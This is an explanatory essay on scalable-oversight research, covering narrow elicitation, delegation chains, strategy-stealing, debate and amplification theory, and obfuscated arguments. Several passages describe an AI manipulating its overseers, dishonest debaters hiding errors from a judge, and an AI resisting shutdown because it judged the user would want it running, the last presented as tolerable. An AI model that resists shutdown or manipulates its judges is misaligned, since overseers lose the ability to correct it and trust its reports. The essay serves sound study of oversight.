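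People mainly need to know why things look the way they do. Suppose a camera shows people who seem safe and well. The ordinary explanation is that they are living normal lives in front of a working camera. But the camera may be pointing at a film, or the figures may be machines or actors pretending to be happy. They may even be the original people, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. A narrow answer has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from all of these alternatives, but it needn't identify which alternative is true. If a kidnapper has replaced someone with a double, the AI may even say the resemblance is a coincidence, as long as it doesn't say that this is the same person having an ordinary day.

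The example of a replaced chair applies this to an AI that describes the world differently from a person. Suppose an AI thinks only in terms of constantly changing fields, and someone asks it whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. It should answer yes, because "the same chair" is how the person explains why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. But if somebody had secretly swapped the chair for an identical one, it would be plainly wrong to answer that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, even if the swap relied on principles nobody understands. If somebody had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, people could argue about whether it was still the same chair, but "nothing has happened to it" would still be false.

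The boundary is less clear when the person's own concept is poor. An AI might know about viruses while its overseers believe that flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air. Narrow elicitation doesn't require the AI to teach them about germs. If ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation the overseers have for people falling ill together, the AI should answer that miasma was present, since something real is causing the pattern they use the word for. If a terrorist found the guest list and poisoned all ten, it should answer that miasma was not the cause. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't reject a training method for getting this case wrong, because the idea of miasma is too crude to settle the right answer. The overseers also give up some understanding, since hearing that miasma was present teaches them nothing about viruses, and they would have to rely on the AI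 for a vaccine.

Sometimes people can replace an unclear question with a clearer one about the past. Suppose an AI has to put a strawberry on a plate. If it builds one atom by atom, there may be no fact about whether the result is really a strawberry. But people can ask whether the object grew on a plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another plant, and so on back to a plant that was alive before the AI did anything unusual.

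This weakens the objection that "What is Alice thinking?" may have no unique answer, because narrow elicitation leaves such questions out. People can still ask whether Alice has eaten or whether the person on the screen is Alice, and those questions normally have answers. A related objection to the 2020 essay was that honesty alone doesn't determine what to say. An honest model still has to choose which true statements to make, how precisely and with what caveats, so it too must work out what its trainer wants to hear. That would reduce its computational advantage over a model that simply tries to please. This objection is much weaker when people fix the form of the answer in advance, as with a yes-or-no question about a diamond.

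Happiness is harder to fit into this scheme. Christiano and colleagues reply that if it is ever unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong, so an AI can avoid such futures. This cautious rule might exclude a good future just because today's words describe it badly. Christiano and colleagues therefore need a way for people's standards to develop.

### Judging one day at a time

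People can't tell from narrow answers which actions are best in the long run. To judge the far future, someone might have to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally, which could require ideas nobody has had yet. Christiano and colleagues propose that a person judge only the next 24 hours and delegate the rest.

Suppose an AI, M, is deciding whether to lock its owner's door tonight. The procedure, in its simplest form, is as follows:

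1. M considers many possible futures. Most of them contain someone the owner could trust with later decisions, usually the owner as they will be tomorrow.
2. The owner asks narrow questions about what happened to each candidate. If tomorrow's owner gets fed when the door is locked but misses a meal when it isn't, the owner will probably prefer the first. The owner doesn't try to work out the long-run effects. The favourite is H₁.
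3. H₁ chooses a favourite, H₂, in the same way. H₁ doesn't exist yet, so M has to predict the choice.
4. H₂ chooses H₃, and so on for a long time.
5. M takes the action today that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

The owner can choose somebody else at any step, for example if they are about to die or think another person would decide more wisely. Someone 10,000 steps along the chain has had about 27 years to learn and reflect. The chain therefore gives M a way to value things today's owner doesn't yet understand.

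Like amplification, the scheme repeats a small step that a person can judge and relies on the repetitions to reach what that person can't. In HCH, though, every question goes to a copy of the same person, who starts afresh with the same knowledge and limited time. The people in the delegation chain keep their memories and can study for years, run experiments and change their minds, so they can acquire knowledge that never passes through a short session. The drawback is that nobody can run the chain today, so M has to predict it, while each round of amplification trains on answers that an assisted person has actually given.

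The real version would be more complicated. M is uncertain about the future, so people would have to choose between probability distributions over successors, and somebody would have to decide how to combine those successors' opinions. A person later in the chain may also wish that M had acted differently earlier, perhaps because there is now no way to get food for the night. M should take that complaint into account before it acts, which requires answering questions such as "What would you say next week if I did this now and that later?" It isn't clear that anyone can get reliable answers to such questions.

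Christiano and colleagues state four assumptions behind the scheme. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while an AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence for them. People must accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to decide what is good, and meanwhile look after the basics by today's moral standards. The AI must be able to reason about what people want and will say, and the people must be basically reasonable. Both need only reason at about the level of the arguments in the 2021 report.

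One worry is drift, in which each person chooses a successor slightly worse than they should and nobody later in the chain notices. If each day carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake that nobody ever corrected, the chain would have only about a 3% chance of getting through ten years without one. At one in a million, the chance would be better than 99%. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already face this risk without AI, since what they do today affects who they will be tomorrow. Those who are cautious about how they change can stay cautious.

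This is a fair reply to someone who expects the scheme to add drift, but it does little to reassure someone who thinks people already drift badly. It also doesn't address M's own mistakes in predicting the chain. But M may not need to predict much. It doesn't have to know what people will value in a century if it can keep them safe and gain resources they can use for whatever they turn out to want. An AI with harmful goals faces a similar problem, because it has to gain resources for future copies of itself, which will do the same for later copies.

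### Manipulation that looks like chance

Narrow elicitation can miss harm that works through details people treat as random. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and Bob answers 7 because tiny machines have altered the electric field in one of his neurons. If someone asks M why Bob picked 7, "chance" is an acceptable narrow answer, because people had no better explanation. If Bob instead answers that Paris is the capital of France, people would explain that he learned this fact and remembers it. M would be plainly wrong to give that explanation if a machine had replaced the part of his brain that stored the fact.

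A skilled manipulator could act entirely through influences that people treat as chance. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist and shows someone a ten-second advertisement. Nothing looks wrong over the next five years, but then that person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. If a chain of delegates ran through this person, it would end in approval of the paperclips.

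The proposed defence relies on such manipulation being rare unless somebody arranges it. Before seeing the advertisement, the person had no strong preference among the many they might have seen, so they should give weight to all the people they might have become, not only the one who saw the marketer's choice. Suppose there were 1,000 equally harmless-looking advertisements. The version of the person who saw the marketer's choice rates a world full of paperclips at +100, and the other 999 rate it at −10. The average rating is −9.89, so M should avoid that world. Nobody has to understand how the advertisement works or know that it was manipulative.

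The sum also shows why the method of combining opinions matters. If the one manipulated version rated paperclips at +10,000, the average would be slightly above zero, and that version would have outweighed the other 999. A limit on how strongly one version can count would prevent this, but the choice of limit is one of the things the scheme leaves unsettled.

M would also have to consider what the marketer might have done instead. This is hard if M knows only that someone is probably trying to manipulate its owner, and can't list the marketer's options. Christiano and colleagues hope that M could work out what would have happened otherwise with the same rough reasoning it uses to foresee the marketer's effect. They think this might remain an open problem even if someone solved narrow elicitation.

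M itself could manipulate tomorrow's owner, since making them feel delighted may be much easier than earning money for them in a competitive economy. To remove this incentive, the person judging a future should not live in it. The judge would ask today's AI about the people in that future, much as the owner of the vault asks about the diamond. M would then gain nothing by manipulating those people into contentment, although the judge may not want the same things they do.

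The averaging rule can also go wrong when nobody is manipulating anyone. Suppose people in slightly unusual air gradually lose their judgment, too slowly for an observer to notice. M considers 1,000 possible atmospheres and finds that people in nearly all of them end up with the same strange opinions. Only those breathing normal air disagree. Under the rule, M would side with the majority, as it did with the advertisements.

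Christiano and colleagues would therefore let M override the average when one condition is closest to those in which people evolved. They wouldn't let it favour what would happen by default, because an adversary may already have shaped that. M still has to judge which changes might damage human thinking. Because the air isn't an adversary, they expect slow, careful change and fairly simple reasoning to be enough here.

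### Competing with systems that use everything

The first two assumptions of the delegation scheme are close to what Christiano calls *strategy-stealing*. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a sure way to win a game if the rules are the same for both players and an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, and both players would win, which is impossible.

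Christiano's looser version assumes that for any strategy an AI could use to shape the long-run future, there is a comparable one that would gain as much influence for people. If AI systems working for people started with 90% of the world's resources, they could copy whatever worked for whoever held the other 10%, and people should keep roughly 90% of the influence. One reader objected that an AI with a fixed goal plans towards that goal, so an AI that is waiting for people to make up their minds can't literally copy its plans. Christiano replied that his assumption is precisely that plans for a fixed goal can be turned into plans for gaining influence that people can use later.

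Even if such a plan exists, people have to recognise it. In the 2020 essay, Christiano worried that "this plan leads to lots of paperclips" might be accessible while "this plan leads to people flourishing" was not. An AI that has learned to predict its total reward over the next fifty minutes may also be able to predict it over fifty years, and could then plan for that. Danger would arise if even one long-term goal that benefits from influence were accessible, but people need a particular goal to be accessible, which is a much stronger requirement.

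Christiano imagined a company that makes every decision by A/B testing, trying two versions of everything and keeping the one that scores better on something easy to measure. Such a company would use up everything it didn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose their goodwill, and it would eventually be unable to hire anyone or satisfy regulators. Christiano feared that people who steer by checkable measures would lose to AI systems that take everything into account, just as this company would lose to an ordinary one.

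Money isn't a safe measure either. A person can check their bank statement, but what matters is who really controls the account and what would happen if they tried to spend the money. Rivals could also offer deals that raise the balance but do hidden harm, such as losing the person an ally or leaking a secret.

This argument is very strong against people who have only checkable measures, but weaker against people who can get honest answers to narrow questions. They understand the question "Could I spend this money?" even if they can't check the answer. Today's owner also doesn't have to put a value on goodwill, because someone later in the chain will be upset if the customers have left, and M can take that into account now. But M has to foresee the loss early enough to prevent it. If only the rival's AI can tell which resources will matter, people will learn what they needed only after the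 rival has it.

A reader of the 2020 essay suggested measuring how well a person could achieve a wide range of goals, since someone with the means to paint many houses blue could probably also get what they really want. Nobody can observe this ability directly, but it may be easier to estimate than a person's true values. Someone replied that estimating it would be progress, but that it omits other important things, including whether people's own thinking stays sound.

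Wei Dai saw a tension between obeying users and competing effectively on their behalf. An AI that defers to its user's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues a goal with all its skill, and the user may not understand a clever strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano answered that he had in mind broad wishes, such as gaining flexible influence and staying in control, rather than narrow instructions like "start a car company". The AI would interpret these wishes as the user would after reflection. Users may not be able to tell whether they are in control, so an AI that relied on their immediate impressions could not protect that control.

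This makes the AI more competitive but gives it more discretion. Another comment pointed out that such an AI might resist a real attempt to shut it down if it concluded that the user, on reflection, would want it to keep running. Christiano expected an AI with a good understanding of people and a realistic sense of its own uncertainty to be right on average in such cases. People who leave knowledge unread therefore have to let an AI act on it, sometimes against what they want at that moment.

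### Time to build a defence

The reviewer who expected safety to always reduce performance somewhat also thought that harmful processes inside an AI might be able to use information that people can't access.

A loss in performance is much more serious if it compounds than if it happens once at the start. Suppose that safe AI systems start with 90% of all resources and increase them by 20% a year, while unsafe ones increase theirs by 25%. After 30 years the safe systems still have about 73%, but after 100 years they have only about 13%.

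The reviewer's answer was to secure a period in which people have superhuman AI systems that serve them and nobody has deployed dangerous ones powerful enough to transform the world. People would use that time to set up a defence. They could also try to agree to stop competing while they decide what they want, but that looks hard to arrange. Under the delegation scheme, AI systems would keep competing on people's behalf while people thought separately.

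Plans for handing safety work over to AI also depend on having enough time. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes a plan in which the successors in the chain are AI systems. People would hand over nearly all the work of building better and safer successors to AIs only slightly more capable than necessary, but would keep control of decisions about long-run values. The post argues that refusing to do so will become less and less competitive. AIs comparable to the best human experts might run more than thirty times as fast as people, so they could do about two and a half years of a person's work in a month.

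The first AIs could be imperfect as long as they were in what Redwood Research calls a "Basin of Good Deference", which means being aligned, wise and capable enough to make their successors more so. The extra effort needed to stay there could be negligible or ten times the work of making AI more capable. The author is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, and tentatively gives AIs that start well a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month.

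That estimate applies after a successful handover. The post mostly assumes that someone has separately made sure that the first AIs aren't secretly working against people and don't behave differently when they know they are being tested. Their trainers would still need a way to check this, and honest answers to narrow questions could help.

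## How much a limited judge can check in theory

All four views depend on how far a person with limited time can check the work of a much more capable AI. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory they take to solve, can make this precise. Researchers model the person as an algorithm, H, with modest computing power, and give the AI unlimited computing power. They then ask which yes-or-no problems H can settle correctly with the AI's help.

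Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, used this approach to study debate, a training method related to amplification. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true, useful information. For example, if Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, Alice can point out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob can reply that an express service takes only two weeks. The systems train by playing to win. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. They thought only experiments could show whether this holds for human judges, but they could prove something similar for algorithms.

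### Six classes of problems

H works in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as n² or n³. For a question 100 symbols long, n³ is a million. Exponential growth is far worse, since 2¹⁰⁰ is more than 10³⁰. Six classes of yes-or-no problems matter here:

| Class | Problems it contains |
|---|---|
| P | An algorithm can solve them in polynomial time |
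| NP | Every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time |
| PSPACE | An algorithm can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| EXP | An algorithm can solve them in exponential time |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time |
| R | Some algorithm always reaches the right answer eventually |

Each class contains the ones above it. H can solve the problems in P without help. If an AI suggests answers with proofs for H to check, H can also handle problems in NP. A debate goes further because an opponent can point out flaws that H would have missed.

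### One path through a debate

Suppose Alice claims that this statement is true, where each letter stands for yes or no:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (z ≠ y)

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each of x, y and z is yes or no, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations of values. In a debate, Alice picks x, then Bob picks y, then Alice picks z. Alice wins if at least one of x and y is yes and z differs from y. She can always win by picking yes for x and the opposite of Bob's choice for z, so the statement is true. If she had to pick z before Bob picked y, Bob could win by copying her choice, so that version of the statement is false.

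A debate over n letters takes n choices, and H only has to put the chosen values into the formula. For 100 letters, there are 100 choices instead of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. But the result is good evidence only if both sides play well. If Alice had carelessly set x to no, Bob could have set y to no, and Alice would have lost a debate about a true statement.

Every problem in PSPACE can be written as a statement like this one, with "there is" and "for every" alternating. Irving and colleagues used this to prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length solves the problem. The judge depends on the problem, so somebody has to give it suitable instructions.

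Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a debate can expose a lie. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice says there are 26. She then has to divide her total between the numbers below 50 and the rest. If she says 15 and 11, Bob challenges the 11, because there are only ten primes from 50 to 99. Alice must divide the 11 in turn, and so on, until she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge can check that 91 is 7 × 13. Reaching a single number takes about seven divisions here, and would take about a hundred for numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰.

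Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They took the results as a sign that a weak judge need not limit what a strong AI can learn to do, if the AI plays well enough.

### How far HCH reaches, and at what level

Hubinger applied the same test to amplification in his 2020 posts on complexity classes. He assumed that H can solve any problem in P and nothing harder, that the AI model can be arbitrarily powerful, and that H can consult the model during training. A method "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, H has some strategy under which any model with the lowest possible training loss always answers correctly.

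The result depends on what the people in HCH can send each other. In *weak HCH*, every message is plain text of polynomial length. In *strong HCH*, a message can also contain pointers, which work like links to documents of any size. Hubinger first proved that weak HCH accesses PSPACE, then proved in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* that it also accesses the larger class EXP.

The proof uses a simple computer with a tape of symbols and a head that reads and rewrites one symbol at a time. If it runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, nobody could write down the whole run, but H can ask about any single step because its number has at most 31 digits. To work out what the computer is doing at step *i*, H asks the model three questions about step *i* − 1: what state the computer was in and which symbol was under its head, which symbol was just to the left, and which was just to the right. H then applies one of the computer's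 rules. For step 0, H looks at the input directly.

A model M with the lowest possible loss gives the same answer as H would give with M's help:

M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q

M must therefore be right about step 0, which makes it right about step 1, and so on to the end.

With pointers, H can pass a link to a tape of any length and change only the symbol under the head. Strong HCH therefore accesses R, the class of yes-or-no problems that some program always answers correctly in finite time. These results about HCH are lower bounds, so it could access larger classes.

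These results are about HCH, the limit of infinitely many levels, so they give less support than they seem to for the view that enough levels reach everything. In the proof for EXP, each level covers only one more step of the computation, so a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps needs about 2¹⁰⁰ levels. When the computer's whole memory fits into one message, the halving trick from the shuffling task needs only about a hundred levels for the same run. This method works for everything in PSPACE.

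Weak HCH can't do better than PSPACE with a polynomial number of levels, because a computer with polynomial memory could work through the whole tree of people one branch at a time, remembering only the current branch. Unless PSPACE and EXP are the same class, reaching EXP therefore requires more levels than anyone could ever run. HCH is also an idealized limit. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that imitation reaches it only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

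H is also an odd model of a person. Sorting is in P, but nobody could sort a trillion numbers by hand, while people can often solve small examples of problems that are very hard in general. Complexity classes describe how effort grows with problem size, but a person has a fixed amount of time. The theorems are best read as showing that a method can turn a weak ability into a stronger one.

### Errors that neither side can find

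When people debated physics questions, one trick was especially hard to defeat. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that contains a fatal error without anyone knowing where the error is. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A small example shows how the trick works. Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks some statement A that has an even chance of being true, such as the result of a calculation that neither side has done, and makes two claims:

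- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together they imply F, so at least one must be wrong. If A is true, the claim "if A, then F" is false. If A is false, that claim counts as true in logic, because it covers only cases where A is true, so the false claim is A. Bob knows that exactly one of the two is false, but not which one.

Alice can now defend each claim in the same way, with a new statement that has an even chance of being true. This gives four claims, of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false. If the judge checks one at random, it will almost certainly be true. Bob can only say that each claim has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that was entirely correct.

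Barnes and Christiano also describe a version with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater can prove that it isn't prime with a quick test that doesn't find its factors. To argue that it is prime, the dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims is false, but a debater who could always identify the false one could factor the number, which is extremely hard for numbers of this kind.

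They didn't think this trick would succeed, since a judge could learn that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. The physics arguments worried them more, because they could construct arguments with hidden errors for every physics question they were studying and couldn't see how to tell them from honest ones. Some honest arguments were also fragile, because the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single small step to decide for the right side.

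A reader suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is this suspicious kind. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but the honest debater's reasons may be hard to defend. For example, a physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will be messy and another clean because they have solved many such problems.

This greatly reduces what debate can guarantee. Barnes and Christiano had raised its theoretical reach from PSPACE to NEXP by adding *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later stages of the debate. Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the checker may use random numbers. In practice,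 these are conclusions supported by arguments short enough for the debaters to write out in full.

Amplification has the same problem. A person may divide a question into subquestions that the assistant can't answer, and the resulting tree of answers can look just like a good one unless someone examines the whole tree. Adding another level of amplification doesn't obviously help, because it may add questions that nobody can answer. Barnes and Christiano therefore thought the problem might be an important limit on both methods.

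### Writing the whole argument out

One response is to accept the limit and work within it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires that the honest debater be able to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. It also counts how many human judgements a debate needs.

Their simplest protocol has three steps:

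1. Alice writes out every step of the work that leads to her answer, including what a person would say wherever the work calls for human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if necessary.

The theorem covers any problem that takes T steps, some of which may be questions to a person. The honest debater needs at most about T log T steps, and the judge asks a fixed number of questions, however large T is. Alice can't hide an error because Bob can go through her steps and find it. In the example with 1,024 claims, Alice would have to write out the work that justifies each claim in steps a person could judge, which would make the error visible.

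Competition between debaters matters when a problem depends on human judgement. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that a single powerful prover can convince a weak judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE by answering a series of well-chosen questions. But this works only if the task has an exact mathematical description, and nobody has one for human judgement. Suppose the answer to a problem is whether an odd number of 1,000 human judgements would be "yes". A single prover can reverse the answer by lying about one of them, and a judge who checks ten at random will catch the lie only 1% of the time. In a debate, Bob would show the judge which one was false.

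People also disagree with one another, so a later protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of how caffeine affects learning, and she says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in one study. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

This works well only if small changes in human opinion don't add up to a large change in the answer. The theorem uses a number K to measure this. If K is 5, changing every probability by one percentage point changes the chance of the final answer by at most five points. The number of human judgements grows with K², but not with the length of the work. (It can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need millions of judgements to settle an objection even if K were 1.)

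The more serious limit is that Alice has to write everything out in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up post about the 2023 paper, considers a model that has learned shortcuts from a huge amount of data. The model might solve a problem in a few steps, but an argument that people could follow might be as long as the model's training data.

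Alice could write much less by expanding only the steps that Bob challenges, but Bob would have to know which step is wrong, and this brings back the hidden errors. If her argument has 1,000 steps and each takes 1,000 smaller steps to justify, she would have to write only 2,000 steps instead of a million when Bob challenges one.

The post suggests that Bob could test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument relies on. If she claims to know that a number has no factors in certain ranges, Bob could multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. Because he knows the factors, he can expose her if she is bluffing. This works only if Bob can make up questions that look like hers and whose answers he knows. The post gives an example, based on the scrambling functions used in cryptography, where this is too hard. Alice might also admit that she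 can't answer Bob's question but insist that her own questions are different, and nobody has found a good general way to show that two questions are equally hard.

### Estimating where the error is

A more promising idea is to stop asking Bob to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, have him estimate how likely each claim is to be true instead. Alice must then show that one of his estimates is wrong. The protocol goes as follows:

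1. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question, and Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice divides the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

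Alice earns points when Bob's estimate is off in the direction she named and loses points when it is off in the other direction. She also starts with a small reward, which is larger on average the more closely Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that the conclusion is false but gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, so she would have done better to give the right answer at the start.

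An honest Alice also needs protection, because Bob might cast a little doubt on every step of a good argument. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A small ρ means that the conclusion isn't too sensitive to errors in the subclaims.

For example, suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. About 100 of the 400 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If someone picked those 100 at random, each of the 400 would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority would be certain to change, so ρ is 4. But if a conclusion needs all ten of its steps to be true, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can have a 10% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 10.

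Stability limits how thinly Bob can spread his doubt across subclaims. If he completely rejects a true conclusion, he must give at least one true subclaim a 1/ρ chance of being false. The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ at every level, so Alice can follow the doubted subclaims down to one that a person can judge and win more there than she lost at earlier levels.

The main theorem has two parts, where *d* is the depth of the argument:

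- If one model can answer every subclaim and the argument is stable, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob, built from a limited number of calls to Alice, who keeps her average payoff to at most her share of correct answers times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error η.

The part of the theorem that guards against a dishonest Alice doesn't need stability. She can use an argument as delicate and confusing as she likes, and on average Bob can still avoid losing to it. The protocol errs on the side of rejecting arguments, since it can't tell a true unstable argument from a false one. (The stability condition in an earlier version contained a mistake that made the main theorem wrong. Three additional authors found and fixed it, and the version of July 2026 contains the corrected proof.)

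This is real progress on hidden errors, but it leaves out many of the long arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano, which are unstable because a single false step ruins the conclusion. It may also require a lot of work from Bob. Under the theorem's bounds, his work grows roughly as ρ²ᵈ, while writing out an entire argument with *q* subclaims at each level takes about *qᵈ* steps. Expanding only one path therefore saves work only if ρ² is less than *q*. An argument that needs every step to hold has ρ equal to *q* and never meets this condition. Bob's work also includes a factor of 2³𐞥, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims. These are proven upper limits, so a trained Bob might need much less work.

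### Fewer questions and fallible judges

Several papers from 2026 change other parts of the setup. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that if a debate can decide a problem at all, the judge needs to inspect only an amount that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. Doubling the problem's size adds only a fixed amount of reading. The result still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it saves human time but doesn't help with hidden errors.

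*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to a single prover and extends efficient proofs to computations that consult human judgement. This would be useful if training two opponents is difficult. The example of the 1,000 judgements shows that a single prover can't match debate on every such problem, at least if people answer only a few questions.

Other researchers have trained language models to take part in such proofs. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes prover-verifier games, which mainly train models to write answers that a weaker verifier can check, and self-proving models, which learn to convince a fixed verifier that each answer is correct. This verifier is supposed to reject incorrect answers from any prover, but how often a model can prove its correct answers depends on the kind of questions it gets.

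These protocols assume that the verifier never makes mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead allows for a person making mistakes while carrying out a check. The person asks a model for details, accepts its claim after enough checks succeed, and rejects it as soon as one fails. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected by mistake.

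A quick random test can detect an error in the product of two large tables of numbers at least half the time. Suppose a person carries out each test correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes only ever make a correct product look wrong. A wrong product then has at most about a 3% chance of passing five tests in a row, while a correct one has about a 77% chance. With ten tests, those chances fall to about 0.1% and 60%. Splitting a question into smaller pieces therefore helps only if the pieces are enough easier to offset the added chances of error.

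A random check also needs a reasonable chance of finding an error. If a schedule violates one of its 1,024 requirements, checking one requirement at random has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the violation. The hidden-error problem can therefore arise even when nobody creates it on purpose.

### What the theorems count as a right answer

Most of these theorems assume perfect play, which trained models only approximate. In the proof for EXP, one wrong answer about an early step can make every later answer wrong. Prover-estimator debate allows only slight imperfection. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, the theorem guarantees that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if both players are within about 2.4 millionths of a point of their best possible payoffs. The protocol may tolerate larger mistakes in practice, but no theorem yet shows that it does.

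The theorems also cover only questions that a computation can settle from the information it has. Irving and colleagues pointed out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody can reveal the coin. Likewise, an assistant that could solve every problem in R would still have to guess f(101) in Christiano's 2016 example. Reaching a larger class of problems therefore differs from ascription universality, which requires the judge to know whatever a particular model knows.

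Barnes and Christiano distinguished knowledge gained by reasoning step by step from knowledge gained by seeing many examples. Debate is meant for the first kind. In principle, the debaters could treat all of a model's training data as part of the question and argue about what it shows. But the argument might then be as long as the data, and its conclusion might rest on many small pieces of evidence that neither side could find again. Barnes and Christiano thought people might need another way to justify trusting what models learn from data, such as a version of imitative generalization.

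The definition of a correct answer is a problem even when both debaters play perfectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used human judgement as the standard of truth in 2023, and left open what happens when people are wrong about some questions. If the fake diamond in the vault would fool any person, however careful, then the "correct" answer in their model is that the diamond is safe, and a debater who is honest in the theorem's sense would win by agreeing with the human simulator.

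## Whether real questions can be divided into checkable parts

The theorems about debate and amplification assume that someone can divide a question into steps a person can judge. Christiano and Dario Amodei spelled out this assumption in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018). They assumed that someone who can't do a whole task can still name the smaller tasks it consists of, and can do very small instances of it without help.

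One example is defending a large computer network. Nobody can watch every server and router, but a person can divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. Repeatedly dividing these jobs leads to questions as small as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

Questions are hard to divide when the answer depends on how the parts interact. Suppose the only signs of an attack are that an employee's password fails twice at 3 a.m. and a router restarts a minute later. Someone who sees only one of these events has no reason to worry. To find the attack, somebody has to look at both together, and a log with a million lines contains about 500 billion pairs.

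But amplification can tolerate a lot of waste. Christiano and colleagues noted that if ten assistants working together do only 10% better than one alone, their answers are still worth training on. The assistants can work one after another, and nobody has to manage their careers or rivalries. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite such problems, which the researchers took as support for their assumption. But organisations employ people who have spent years learning a trade, whereas each person in Christiano's scheme has about a day.

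### A textbook by people who have never met calculus

In his 2016 essay on capability amplification, Christiano described a task that seems to resist division. A team of any size has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, but each member works for only one day and has never learned calculus. A day's reading may not be enough to teach them general relativity, in which case no member will ever understand it. The understanding would have to be spread across the team, whose members must still write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly.

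Some of the tools such a team would need are easy to describe. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied these ideas with human volunteers, describes workers who have 15 minutes each. A worker who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 can ask others for 300 × 5,019 and 51 × 5,019, then add their answers (1,505,700 and 255,969) to get 1,761,669. Workers can also leave notes for later workers and, as in strong HCH, pass on links to documents they haven't read.

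If there is a program that writes excellent physics textbooks, the team could run it by hand, as the clerks did with the chess program. But somebody would first have to find the program, and the team couldn't tell whether the book it produced was any good.

To write the book using their own judgement, the workers would have to check its sentences. They could easily check "The derivative of x² is 2x" by comparing it with a rule in somebody's notes. It is harder to check "A falling astronaut feels no gravity because she is following the straightest available path through spacetime." A worker can look up "straightest path", but the definition is full of other unfamiliar terms, each with its own page of notes. By working through those notes, the team might confirm that the sentence agrees with the definitions. It is much harder to look up whether the sentence would give a student the right picture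 or a slightly wrong one that causes trouble two chapters later.

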